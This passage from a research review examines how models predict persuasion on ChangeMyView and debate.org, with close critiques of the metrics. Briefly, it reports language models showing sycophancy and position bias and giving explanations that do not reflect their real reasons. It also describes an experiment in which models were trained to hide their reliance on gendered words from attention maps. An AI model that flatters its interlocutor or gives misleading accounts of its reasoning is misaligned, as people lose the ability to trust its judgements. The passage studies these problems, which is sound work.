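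Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation should do. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the dispute and distinguishes a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model reached its answer, from a plausible one, which people find convincing. It describes an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues in which the explanations were plausible but not faithful. The researchers trained models to rely on gendered words while giving those words very little attention, and people who saw the attention maps wrongly believed the models were unbiased. The check on 30 posts compares the attention weights with what successful challengers addressed, so it doesn't directly measure either property. The weights could pass the check even if they had little effect on the model's predictions.

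A test of faithfulness would delete the highlighted sentences from a post and measure how much the prediction changes, compared with deleting other sentences of similar length. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) runs this kind of test on legal cases. To show that an OP is ready to give up a particular sentence, researchers would need an experiment with people that randomly assigns which of the OP's reasons each challenger must address.

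## Modelling support and attack across a whole discussion

An OP in a busy discussion reads many replies, and the one that wins the delta may have succeeded partly because of the others. A model that compares a single reply with the post cannot capture this, so some researchers have modelled the whole discussion, either as a sequence of comments or as a graph of statements that support and attack each other.

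### Several comments, one change of mind

Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020), in *In Opinion Holders' Shoes*, give an example in which the OP calls random encounters, as in the Final Fantasy games, a bad game mechanic. One challenger says in passing that random encounters survived because people liked them, and the OP doesn't respond to that point. Two others argue with the OP about whether random rewards are addictive and whether fun is subjective. A fourth then remarks that some people enjoy this sort of mechanic, and the OP admits feeling sentimental about random encounters and not quite wanting them to disappear. The first and fourth challengers make much the same point, but the OP credits only the fourth. Guo and colleagues call this build-up cumulative influence.

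The model takes all the comments in a discussion, in the order they were posted, and predicts which ones won a delta. The 683 test discussions contain 59,161 comments, of which 2% won one. The data excludes discussions without a delta, so the model predicts when an OP changed their mind, not whether they did.

A logistic regression would judge each comment separately. Guo and colleagues use a conditional random field (CRF), which scores a whole list of labels at once. If x is the list of comments and y a list of yes-or-no labels, the probability of y is

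P(y | x) = exp(Σₜ Σₖ λₖ fₖ(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, x)) / Z(x)

Each fₖ is a feature computed from the comment at position t, its label and the label before it, and λₖ is its learned weight. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible lists add up to 1. The features cover a comment's wording, its place in the discussion and its relation to other comments. One of them measures how positively the OP responded to the most similar earlier comment, since an OP who has already rejected a point may well reject it again.

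The table includes average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 0.02, the share of comments that won a delta.

| Model | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, word overlap with the post | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| CRF, whole discussion | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| CRF, discussion split into rounds | 0.27 | 0.90 |
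| CRF with added links between distant comments | 0.14 | 0.70 |

With the same features, treating the discussion as a sequence adds 0.05 to average precision and 0.01 to AUC. Splitting it into rounds, each starting with a comment from the OP, adds a little more. But this gain may have little to do with cumulative influence. An OP has to reply to award a delta, so winning comments may tend to come just before the OP's next comment, and the model can use each comment's position in its round.

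The high AUC also depends on which comments the model has to rank. When Guo and colleagues kept only the comments that the OP answered, the AUC fell to 0.73, close to the 0.72 that Jo and colleagues reported for similar data. Much of the difference probably comes from recognising comments that the OP was never likely to answer. A comment's position in the discussion has by far the largest weight of any feature, and later comments are less likely to win.

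The added links were meant to represent influence between distant comments, such as the two about people liking random encounters. They connect a comment to the one it replies to and to earlier comments with similar wording. Guo and colleagues suggest that the links failed because the rules for drawing them were fixed in advance and not learned. They also trained the linked model with different software and a different method, so the links may not be the only reason for the drop.

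Guo and colleagues also asked 29 US military reservists to rate the comments in 72 discussions for persuasiveness. The average ratings correlated only weakly with deltas (0.16). In a follow-up with 46 computer science students, "attacking logic" was a frequent reason for a high rating even when the OP had not awarded a delta. The follow-up used only comments the model had got wrong, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that an attack can look strong to outsiders without persuading the OP.

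### Debates as graphs of sentences

Mai, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence Graph Network for Online Debate Analysis*, model a debate as both a sequence and a graph. Like Li and colleagues, they predict the winners of debates on debate.org. Each sentence is a node, and three kinds of link connect it to nearby sentences in its turn, to the same debater's previous turn, and to the opponent's previous turn. The network processes the turns in order, using attention to gather information along each kind of link and then updating the sentences in that turn.

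The network picked the winner 67.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the model by Zeng and colleagues and 52.5% for always choosing the more common winning side. The test set has roughly 490 debates, so the network got about seven more right than the earlier model. Removing the links to the opponent's previous turn lowered accuracy to 56.2%, a much larger drop than removing either of the other kinds of link caused. Mai and colleagues conclude that answering the opponent is crucial.

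That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the links between turns depend only on similar wording. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence repeating the opponent's point in agreement would also count as a counterargument. Their counts also don't show that winners answer their opponents more. With a stricter rule for similarity, winners have 6.96 such links per turn and losers 6.78, but winners also write more sentences and have slightly fewer links per sentence.

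### Gradual semantics

Gradual semantics is a family of rules for working out which statements in a graph of support and attack are strongest. A rule of this kind gives each statement an initial strength, then adjusts it according to the strength of the statement's supporters and attackers. These can have supporters and attackers of their own, so an attack weakens its target less if somebody has answered it well.

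Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, divides the calculation into two steps. Aggregation adds up the strengths of a statement's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. Influence combines the result, E, with the initial strength b to produce a new strength between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − b) / b) × exp(−E))

Suppose a claim starts at 0.6 and has one attacker of strength 0.8. E is −0.8, and the claim falls to about 0.40. Adding a supporter of strength 0.8 cancels the attack and returns the claim to 0.6. In a graph without loops, a program can calculate every strength in a single pass, starting from the statements that nothing supports or attacks.

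Theorists judge these rules by the properties they guarantee. One property, stability, requires a statement with no supporters or attackers to keep its initial strength. Potyka's rule has this property, as do the three established rules that Potyka compares it with. None of the properties concerns persuading people, so experiments are needed to test whether the strengths can predict a delta.

A language model might also make a similar assessment simply by reading a debate. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) gave four models from 2024 the text of debates without the graph, asked them to rank the arguments, and compared their rankings with those from QuAD, another gradual semantics. On short online debates, the average rank correlation was 0.11 with a simple instruction and 0.46 with worked examples. On the two acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* that contain more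 than 30 arguments, the correlation was about 0.3 even with worked examples. At least for models of that generation, calculating argument strengths explicitly gives a different result from asking a model to rank the arguments.

### How NARS builds its graph

*Have You Been Convinced?* applies gradual semantics to ChangeMyView with a system called NARS (Neuro-symbolic Argumentation Reasoning System). Language models extract the graph, and a fixed formula calculates the strengths. The system works in seven steps:

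1. A language model splits the discussion into short units, usually clauses. "Climate change is real and it threatens our future" becomes two units.
2. For each unit, a search program retrieves up to ten later units with a similar meaning, plus up to five of the units that come next.
3. Another language model decides whether each retrieved unit supports the earlier one, attacks it or does neither. It answers twice, and a third time if its answers differ.
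4. The system drops units without any relation and joins the rest into a graph. A language model picks out the OP's central claim, and a person checks the choice.
5. Each statement receives an initial strength.
6. The system updates all the strengths until they stop changing.
7. If the strength of the central claim has changed by at least a set threshold, the system predicts that the OP changed their mind.

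The graph often falls into separate pieces. One version of NARS keeps only the piece that contains the central claim. Another attaches the remaining pieces through their most similar statements, using lower-weight links.

The researchers compare four ways of setting the initial strengths. The simplest gives every statement a strength of 1. The topic-based method scores how relevant a statement is to the central claim, using a model trained on human ratings. The graph-based method uses PageRank, which scores a statement higher when many others point to it, especially well-connected ones. A hybrid combines relevance with PageRank and gives PageRank more weight near the central claim. The researchers also use an ensemble, which predicts persuasion when at least two of the four methods do.

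From 500 discussions, the system extracted 45,689 units and retrieved 350,101 pairs for labelling. Removing discussions with very small graphs left the CMV2BAS dataset, which has 384 discussions, 24,407 statements and 48,166 relations. Labelling took 9 to 12 minutes for every ten units, or at least four weeks in total if the batches ran one after another.

The retrieval step limits what the graph can represent. A unit can support or attack only something that came before it. If someone gives a reason and then draws a conclusion, the system can't record that the reason supports the conclusion. Morio and colleagues' findings suggest that this order is common on ChangeMyView. The search for similar meanings may also miss a challenger's attack on a claim if it comes from an unexpected angle.

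The researchers excluded nearly a quarter of the discussions because their graphs were too small, although every discussion had at least 30 sentences. The extraction may therefore have missed many relations. The researchers checked samples of the output after each step, but they report only that it was largely stable, with minor inconsistencies. They give no error rate for the relations, so it is hard to tell how many were missed. A language model asked the same question two or three times can give the same wrong answer each time, so consistent output is not necessarily correct. Relations were also the weakest part of AMPERSAND, the earlier extraction program.

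### Why support drowns out attack

At each update, NARS calculates the net influence u on a statement from its initial strength b and the current strengths of its supporters and attackers:

u = β × b + (sum of supporters' strengths) − 3 × (sum of attackers' strengths)

It converts u into a target between 0 and 1, and moves the statement's current strength s halfway towards it:

target = 1 / (1 + exp(−u / τ))

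new s = 0.5 × s + 0.5 × target

The researchers set β to 0.1 and τ to 0.2. They multiply attacks by three because the extracted graphs contain far more support than attack.

Suppose every statement starts at 1, and the central claim has one attacker and one supporter, neither of which has incoming links. For each of them, u is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.5, so both settle at 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.622. For the central claim, u is 0.1 + 0.622 − 3 × 0.622, or about −1.145. Dividing by 0.2 gives −5.72, so the claim settles at about 0.003. The table shows how the result changes as the number of supporters grows. The last column uses a threshold of 0.3, as in the main experiments.

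| Attackers | Supporters | Final strength of the claim | Change from 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.997 | Persuaded |
| 1 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Persuaded |
| 1 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Persuaded |
| 1 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Not persuaded |
| 1 | 5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | Not persuaded |

The rule works almost like a vote in which an attacker has three votes and a supporter has one. With four supporters, a single attack has little effect, however good it is. The researchers call this failure support dominance, and report that multiplying attacks by three improved the results only slightly.

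The formula also doesn't distinguish between speakers, so the OP's own reasons count as support. In the library example, the OP gives three reasons for closing the building. If a challenger attacks the proposal directly, the claim ends at 0.62 and the system predicts persuasion. With a fourth reason from the OP, such as the state of the roof, the claim would end at 0.97 and the prediction would change. OPs who give more reasons would therefore look harder to persuade, even if the extra reasons matter little to them.

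Now suppose the challenger attacks only the first reason, that everything in the library is available online. The attack reduces that reason's strength to almost zero, but the other two reasons keep the central claim's strength at 0.999. NARS would predict no change of mind, even if the OP cared mainly about the first reason. The models in the previous section are trained to identify which reasons are vulnerable, whereas this version of NARS gives every reason the same initial strength and every support link the same weight.

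The researchers identify a further problem they call signal attenuation, in which a distant attack loses its effect before it reaches the central claim. In a chain of four statements, each supporting the next, their values settle at about 0.622, 0.974, 0.995 and 0.996 without any attack. An attack on the first statement reduces its value to nearly zero and the second's to 0.622, but the third's falls only to 0.974 and the fourth's by less than 0.001. A challenger who undermines the evidence at the bottom of a long argument would therefore have almost no effect on its conclusion.

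### Results on 384 discussions

Of the 384 discussions, 202 ended with a delta. The table shows the version of NARS that attaches separate pieces of the graph, with a threshold of 0.3. The logistic regression, trained on 100 other discussions, uses four numbers from the graph: attacks on the central claim, all attacks, the ratio of support to attack, and links pointing to the central claim.

| Method | F1 | AUC |
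|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.527 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on four graph counts | 0.564 | 0.587 |
| NARS, all strengths start at 1 | 0.520 | 0.564 |
| NARS, graph-based strengths | 0.549 | 0.469 |
| NARS, topic-based strengths | 0.511 | 0.470 |
| NARS, hybrid strengths | 0.505 | 0.511 |
| NARS, ensemble | 0.568 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, discussion only | 0.253 | 0.523 |
| GPT-oss 20B, discussion only | 0.134 | 0.504 |

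*Have You Been Convinced?* concludes that NARS moderately outperforms both the random and the feature-based baselines, with an F1 of 0.57 and an AUC of 0.56. These are the best NARS scores, but the F1 comes from the ensemble, whose AUC is close to chance, and the AUC comes from using equal initial strengths, which gives a lower F1 than random guessing. The logistic regression on four simple counts has a higher AUC than any version of NARS. Its F1 is only 0.005 below the ensemble's, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.62. The results therefore don't support the claim that NARS outperforms the feature-based baseline.

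F1 is also misleading on this dataset because 53% of the discussions ended with a delta. A program that always predicted persuasion would have an F1 of 0.69, higher than any method in the table. The ensemble's accuracy and F1 imply that it predicted persuasion in 245 discussions and was right in 127. That is 52%, no better than choosing 245 discussions at random. Its rule favours positive predictions because it counts a two–two split as persuasion.

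With equal initial strengths, the system seems to predict persuasion slightly better than chance. Its figures imply that it predicted persuasion 156 times and was right 93 times (60%). The confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.503 to 0.618, so the lower end is just above chance. The system would be less useful on the forum than these results suggest, because the sample was balanced. Before the researchers balanced the data, 18% of the suitable discussions had a delta. At that rate, about 23% of the system's predictions of persuasion would be correct.

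The two language models received no training examples, and adding the extracted graph and the hybrid strengths to their instructions made almost no difference. Their low F1 scores suggest that they seldom predicted a change of mind. All six of their reported accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 291 discussions, but none matches a whole number out of 384, so they may have been tested on fewer discussions than NARS. Both are small open models, and stronger models have done better in other tests of persuasion, so their poor results here are weak evidence that a formal calculation is necessary.

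### Problems with the threshold and the data

The researchers describe persuasion as a fall in the strength of the central claim, but their formula uses the absolute change, so a rise also counts. This makes no difference when every statement starts at 1, since the strengths can only fall. With the other methods, the formula can predict persuasion when the claim has become stronger. For example, if an unattacked claim and its only supporting statement both start at 0.2, the claim rises to about 0.94, and the change of 0.74 is well above the threshold. This may help explain why the graph-based and topic-based strengths have an AUC below 0.5.

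The formula also lacks stability, the property that a statement with no incoming links keeps its initial strength. Under NARS, a statement that starts at 1 settles at 0.62 even if nobody attacks it, and that fall of 0.38 exceeds the threshold of 0.3. The system makes sure that the central claim has at least one incoming link, but if the only supporter is attacked, the claim still ends at about 0.62 and the system predicts persuasion.

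The researchers consider the choice of initial strengths the main bottleneck, but with these settings initial strengths have little influence on the calculation. Each update uses only a tenth of a statement's initial strength, so a statement with no incoming links always ends between 0.50 and 0.62. The choice matters more at the end, when the system subtracts the central claim's initial strength from its final one. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from the initial strength they give that one claim rather than from how well they measure argument strength.

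Discussion length is another possible explanation for the results. In the original 500, discussions without a delta averaged 108 sentences and those with one averaged 78. Longer discussions have room for more statements and relations, so both NARS and the four graph counts may partly measure length. The researchers didn't test a model that uses only the number of sentences, and the signal is so weak that a modest difference in length could account for it.

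The threshold of 0.3 was the most balanced of five values the researchers tried on the same 384 discussions, so the F1 scores may be somewhat optimistic. The range of topics is also narrow, because the researchers chose health, migration, climate and European integration as politically polarising subjects that tend to attract argument. The system might do better on questions where people are less committed, such as whether random encounters make a good game, but the experiment can't show this.

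### Strength in the graph and success with an audience

A larger test on debate.org suggests that better settings might not be enough. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule, in which an argument loses strength when others attack it and regains some when others attack its attackers. They estimated each attack with a program that detects contradictions, added up the strengths of each side's arguments and predicted that the side with the higher total would win the vote. On 5,717 debates, the accuracy was 49% to 50%. Always choosing the side against the proposition would have been right about 59% of the time, if the test debates were like the full set. The difference between the two sides' totals had almost no correlation with the margin of victory (−0.009).

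GRASP does not learn from the text or from past votes which arguments people find convincing, unlike the models by Li and colleagues and by Mai and colleagues, which did better on debates from the same site. Misra and colleagues designed GRASP to measure how well an argument withstands the objections people have actually raised, not to predict persuasion. They treat its failure to predict votes as evidence that this quality is separate from persuasiveness. An argument may go unrefuted because nobody thought it worth answering, and an OP may give up a view after a single objection even though others in the discussion have defended it well.

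## Large language models as judges of what will persuade

A large language model can judge a reply from its text alone, without anyone first extracting claims or drawing a graph. Researchers use these models in three ways. Some ask the model outright whether a reply won a delta. Others have it rate qualities of the reply, such as how interesting it is, and train a simpler classifier on the ratings. Still others show it only the first part of a discussion and ask how likely the OP is to award a delta by the end. The two small models tested alongside NARS did badly when asked outright, but other studies cover more models and all three methods.

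### Early tests and the order of the replies

An early test, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala and colleagues, 2024), used 833 political debates from debate.org. It tested whether four models could identify which side made the more convincing arguments, or whether the debate was a tie. GPT-4 matched the majority of voters 60.5% of the time, about as often as an individual voter did (60.7%). The rate was 42.7% for GPT-3.5 and only 24.9% for Llama 2, which is worse than guessing at random among the three answers.

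Labruna and colleagues showed four models pairs of ChangeMyView replies and asked which reply was more persuasive. The models' choices depended more on the order of the replies than on their content. Gemma 3 12B picked the winning reply in 85% of pairs when it came second, but in only 31% when it came first. The other three models also favoured the second reply. With the order randomised, the four models were right 56% to 60% of the time.

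Labruna and colleagues had five models score each reply in a separate prompt. Without the original post, the models picked the winning reply in only 54% to 57% of pairs, three to six percentage points lower than when the post was included. This fits the idea that a reply's success depends partly on the post it answers.

### Asking a model to change its mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* paired 3,016 winning root replies from the collection by Tan and colleagues with randomly chosen losing replies to the same posts. Eight models judged every reply separately: GPT-5.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In the first-person version, the model played the OP and decided whether the reply had changed its view. In the third-person version, the model predicted, as an outside observer, what the OP would do.

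The study measured how well the models' judgments matched the real deltas using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. With the first-person prompt, kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so these values correspond to accuracies of about 54% and 59%.

The study concludes that the models diverge substantially from humans, but it compares them only with the person who wrote each post. Hidey and McKeown's untrained annotators predicted that person's decisions only about as well as the models did. The low agreement may therefore reflect how hard it is to predict a stranger's response, as well as any difference between people and models.

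The models agreed with one another more than with the OPs, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.55. The study suggests that they share a way of judging specific to language models. But it didn't test human bystanders, who might also agree with each other more than with the OP.

How often a model accepted a reply depended heavily on the prompt. The table shows the share of winning and losing replies that each model accepted, calculated from the study's error rates.

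| Model and prompt | Winning replies accepted | Losing replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, first-person | 38% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, first-person | 57% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, first-person | 84% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, third-person | 24% | 17% |

Gemini went from accepting most replies to rejecting most, but the gap between winning and losing replies hardly changed (nine points against six). All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers. The study links this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever addresses them, since the first-person prompt presents the reply as a direct challenge to the model. Whatever the cause, the share of replies a model accepts is a poor estimate of how many people they would persuade.

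### Where models and people part

To find out which cues matter, the study fitted one regression to the OPs' decisions and another to the models' first-person judgements. An odds ratio above 1 means a feature is associated with acceptance, and one below 1 with rejection. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Feature | OPs | Models |
|---|---|---|
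| Longer reply | 1.46* | 1.36* |
| Links in the reply | 1.16* | 1.11* |
| Fewer words shared with the post | 1.15* | 0.91* |
| Definitive words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07* | 1.01 |
| Lists or similar formatting in the reply | 1.06 | 1.05* |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 | 0.90* |
| Longer post | 0.95* | 0.83* |
| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 | 1.16* |

OPs and the models differed most clearly on new content. OPs favoured replies that moved away from the wording of the post, as Tan and colleagues had also found, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to it. A writing assistant built on these models could therefore wrongly advise challengers to stay close to the post's wording.

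Some of the other differences between models and OPs are weaker than they appear. For example, the study lists formatting among the things that models favour, but its odds ratio is almost the same for models and OPs. Only the models' result is statistically significant, probably because their regression pools eight judgements of every reply.

The comparisons for features of the post are also misleading because every post contributes equal numbers of winning and losing replies. A post's length or use of "I" therefore can't by itself predict which replies won, and the OPs' odds ratios for these features had to be close to 1, whatever makes people open to persuasion. The models may be right to treat "I" as a sign of openness, since Tan and colleagues found that OPs who write "I" change their minds more often.

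The study also used GPT-5.1 to label each reply for logos, pathos and ethos. Replies that relied on emotion alone won a delta 42% of the time, but the models accepted only 24% of them on average. Only about 60 replies (1% of the data) were of this kind, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Replies that combined all three appeals were much more common and won 57% of the time, while the models accepted 66% of them. These comparisons don't control for length, and replies that combine all three appeals are likely to be long. Agreement did not differ measurably between OPs' claims of fact, value and policy.

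### Ratings for a simpler classifier

Instead of asking for a verdict, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, had three models rate replies on qualities from psychological research. The models, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B, gave each reply a score from 1 to 5 on eight features:

- how influential it is
- how interesting it is
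- how interesting it would be if true
- how positive it is
- how negative it is
- how likely people are to share it
- how truthful it seems
- how well it holds attention

A ninth number is an estimate of how far the reply would shift a reader's belief. It comes from a regression on earlier experiments in which people rated messages on similar features and reported their beliefs before and after reading them. The nine numbers go into a random forest, a set of 300 decision trees that each sort replies by their scores and vote on the outcome. Hoang and colleagues trained and tested the forest on the matched pairs from Tan and colleagues.

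| Model | Direct choice between two replies | Belief estimate alone | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 64.9% | 54.3% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.9% | 63.8% | 82.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.7% | 58.2% | 72.6% |

The researchers measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much prediction accuracy fell. The most important feature was "interesting if true" with Llama's ratings, attention with Gemma's and influence with Mixtral's. Truthfulness was consistently among the least important, perhaps because replies on the forum vary little in factual accuracy. Adding combinations of features made almost no difference.

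An accuracy of 82% would be a large advance, since other systems score between about 60% and 70% on these pairs. But the order of the replies may have inflated the result. The prompt shows the model both replies together and asks for ratings of both, and Hoang and colleagues don't report randomising their order. If the winner always came first, and the model tended to give the first reply a 4 for attention and the second a 3, the random forest could learn that a 4 means success. It would then do well on the test pairs too, without having learned anything about persuasion.

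The direct choices in the table show no extreme preference for one position, which counts against this explanation. But a random forest can use much smaller regularities, especially across nine inputs. Labruna and colleagues' result adds to the doubt, because their small network also learned from a language model's ratings, but with a separate prompt for each rating, and the network's accuracy never exceeded 65%. Their features were different, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Repeating the hybrid experiment with separate prompts would settle the question. Until then, the 82% figure and the ranking of features are weak evidence.

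### Forecasting an unfinished discussion

A forecast made during a discussion can be more useful than a judgment made afterwards. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) describes tools that alert moderators when a conversation seems likely to turn hostile, so they can step in early. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) developed a general test of such forecasts. They cut each conversation off at a random turn and ask a model for the probability of a later outcome, such as a sale or a personal attack.

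These probabilities should be calibrated. If a model gives many discussions a 70% chance of a delta, about 70% of them should end with one. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model could achieve it by giving every discussion the average success rate. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines as

(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the OP awards a delta and 0.64 if not. Always answering 0.5 gives an average of 0.25, and always giving the true success rate b gives b × (1 − b). The skill score shows the improvement over a reference forecast:

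skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / reference Brier score)

A positive skill score means the model beats the reference. Raw Brier scores are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on how common success is. If 1% of comments win a delta, a constant forecast of 1% scores about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the forecast doesn't distinguish winning comments from the rest.

Freeborn and colleagues applied this method to ChangeMyView with two versions of Llama 3.1. Each model read the post and the discussion up to a random turn, reasoned step by step, and rated the chance of a delta from 1 to 10. The researchers converted a rating k into a probability of (k − 1)/9, so a 7 became 0.67. They then rescaled the forecasts using a small amount of data with known outcomes.

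Sicilia and colleagues rescale each probability by converting it to log-odds, dividing by one number, subtracting another and converting the result back. Dividing by 4 and subtracting nothing, for example, turns a forecast of 0.90 into 0.63 and one of 0.10 into 0.37. This corrects overconfidence but leaves the ranking of the discussions unchanged, so it can't make a model better at telling them apart.

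| Model | Brier score | Brier score, rescaled | Skill | Skill, rescaled | F1 | F1, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.282 | 0.236 | −0.222 | −0.022 | 0.637 | 0.765 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.312 | 0.238 | −0.350 | −0.030 | 0.555 | 0.776 |

Both models read half-finished discussions. Before rescaling, both did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and the larger model did worse than the smaller. Rescaling helped, but the skill scores remained slightly negative, so the models did no better than always forecasting the average success rate.

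The rise in F1 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always predicted a delta would score almost exactly as well as the rescaled models. Freeborn and colleagues describe the reference for the skill scores as the base rate, and the scores imply a reference Brier score of about 0.231, which corresponds to a success rate of about 64%. At that rate, always predicting a delta gives an F1 of 0.78. Rescaling may simply have pushed most forecasts above 0.5.

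Freeborn and colleagues then combined the raw forecast with the ten persuasion strategies whose coefficients suggested that concessions help. One regression added the strategies to the forecast, and another let the weight of each strategy depend on the forecast. The second consistently did better. The researchers conclude that strategies markedly improve prediction, but they give no Brier score for the combined models, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A forecast with negative skill is also easy to improve on. The comparison is fair only if the strategies come from replies that the forecaster had already read.

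Results on other kinds of conversation suggest that better forecasts are possible. Sicilia and colleagues tested GPT-4 on eight tasks, including bargaining, court cases and appeals for charity, and its corrected forecasts were up to 9% better than predicting the average outcome rate. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on real outcomes, its Brier score on the kinds of conversation it had trained on was about 11% better than the 70-billion-parameter version's without this training. Training on finished ChangeMyView discussions might therefore help more than rescaling a general model's answers. GPT-4 also underestimated the probability of unpleasant outcomes, such as personal attacks and refusals to donate, by about 11 percentage points. If later models have the same bias, they may overestimate how often people agree.

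### Newer models

GPT-5.5 is the most capable model in these tests on real deltas. Evidence on later models comes from related tasks. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 estimated probabilities from scientific evidence, and their Brier scores were worse than that of a constant 50% forecast. They distinguished the outcomes better than chance, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Training smaller models to give accurate probabilities improved both discrimination and calibration. Weighing evidence is a different task from predicting an OP's reaction, but the result suggests that greater general ability doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts.

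Tests of how persuasive language models are also depend on judging persuasion, because another model often plays the audience or the judge. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine such tests on the same fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Seven models came first on at least one test, and the average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25. The task seemed to matter more than the scoring method, and some models refused the manipulative tasks, so poor judging isn't necessarily the cause of the disagreement.

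Dementaviciute and colleagues also report that, in earlier research, automated scores of arguments agreed strongly with human ratings, but results for measures of changed beliefs or behaviour were mixed. A model may therefore be reasonably good at judging which arguments look strong to readers in general, but much worse at predicting whether a particular reader will change their mind.

### Old threads in the training data

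The discussions in the collection by Tan and colleagues have been public for more than a decade, so the training data of most language models probably includes at least some of them. A full thread includes the OP's delta and the explanation for it. A model that had memorized the thread could give the right answer without judging the argument.

Rescala and colleagues tested for contamination by prompting GPT-4 with 100 excerpts from their debates. The model could not reproduce any complete text, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out contamination. Training data that included a debate might help a model identify who won, even if the model can't reproduce the text.

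Labruna and colleagues instead tested their method on a set of arguments that Anthropic released in 2024, which they argue the models could not have seen in training. That claim is hard to rely on because two of the models, Gemma 3 and o3, came out in 2025. Even if the data were new to the models, success on a different dataset can't rule out that they had memorized the old threads.

The modest scores are better evidence against memorisation. Contamination should inflate a model's accuracy, yet GPT-5.5 was right only 59% of the time, so it can't have recalled many of the answers. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation for the 82% in the hybrid study, because that score came from the smallest of the three models and larger models generally memorise more.

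The cleanest test would use discussions that began after a model's training ended. But recent threads may contain replies written by language models, and a model may favour writing that resembles its own. Researchers would have to exclude those replies or measure their effect.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Language models usually explain their judgements fluently, but these explanations may not reveal why arguments succeed. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* prompts the model to give its verdict before its justification. Because a language model produces text in order, the written justification can't have influenced the verdict. As an additional check, GPT-5.1 scored how much change of mind the justifications expressed, and the main cues stayed the same. This shows that the verdicts and justifications are consistent, but not that the stated reasons caused the verdicts.

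When a model gives its reasons before its answer, the reasons can affect the answer, but they don't reliably make it more accurate. When Rescala and colleagues asked models to reason before predicting people's political views from their personal details, accuracy changed little. The models also gave similar reasons but often reached different answers (kappa was below 0.2 for most pairs). Labruna and colleagues found that asking for an explanation along with the score changed accuracy by −5.0 to +1.4 points when the models had the original post.

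*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models a disputed question and two passages with opposite answers, and recorded how often the models' answers matched each passage. It also asked the models directly whether each passage was convincing. The two measures had little correlation, so a passage that a model calls convincing may have little influence on its answers.

As with attention weights, changing the input is a better way to find out what drives a judgement than reading the model's explanation. In the experiment with reversed replies, Gemma 3 scored 31% in one order and 85% in the other, so it must have chosen whichever reply came second in at least 54% of pairs. If it had explained those choices by the quality of the arguments, the explanations would have been wrong.

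## Effects of speaker, audience and website

ChangeMyView shows each challenger's number of past deltas beside their username, so the OP can see the challenger's record as well as the reply. The OP's existing beliefs also make some arguments easier to accept than others. If people who argue well also have high delta counts, or choose posts whose authors already partly agree with them, a model that uses only the text will overestimate the argument's effect.

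### Who makes the argument

In *Analyzing Persuasion Strategies of Debaters on Social Media*, Wiegmann, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2022) compared people instead of individual replies. For each of 13,254 challengers who had replied directly to at least ten posts, they calculated the share of those replies that won a delta. About 80% of the challengers had never won one. They called debaters "good" if at least 5% of these replies won a delta, "average" if fewer did, and "poor" if none did. They matched each good debater with an average and a poor one who had a similar number of comments and, where possible, a similar comment length, giving 3,801 debaters in total.

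Programs trained on the hand-labelled collections from 2017 and 2019 labelled every sentence, and a logistic regression predicted which debaters were good. Random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.50.

| Features | Good or average | Good or poor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and premise types | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Elementary units (fact, testimony and so on) | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Words shared with the post | 0.58 | 0.67 |
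| Bag of words | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Sentence complexity | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Frames | 0.70 | 0.72 |

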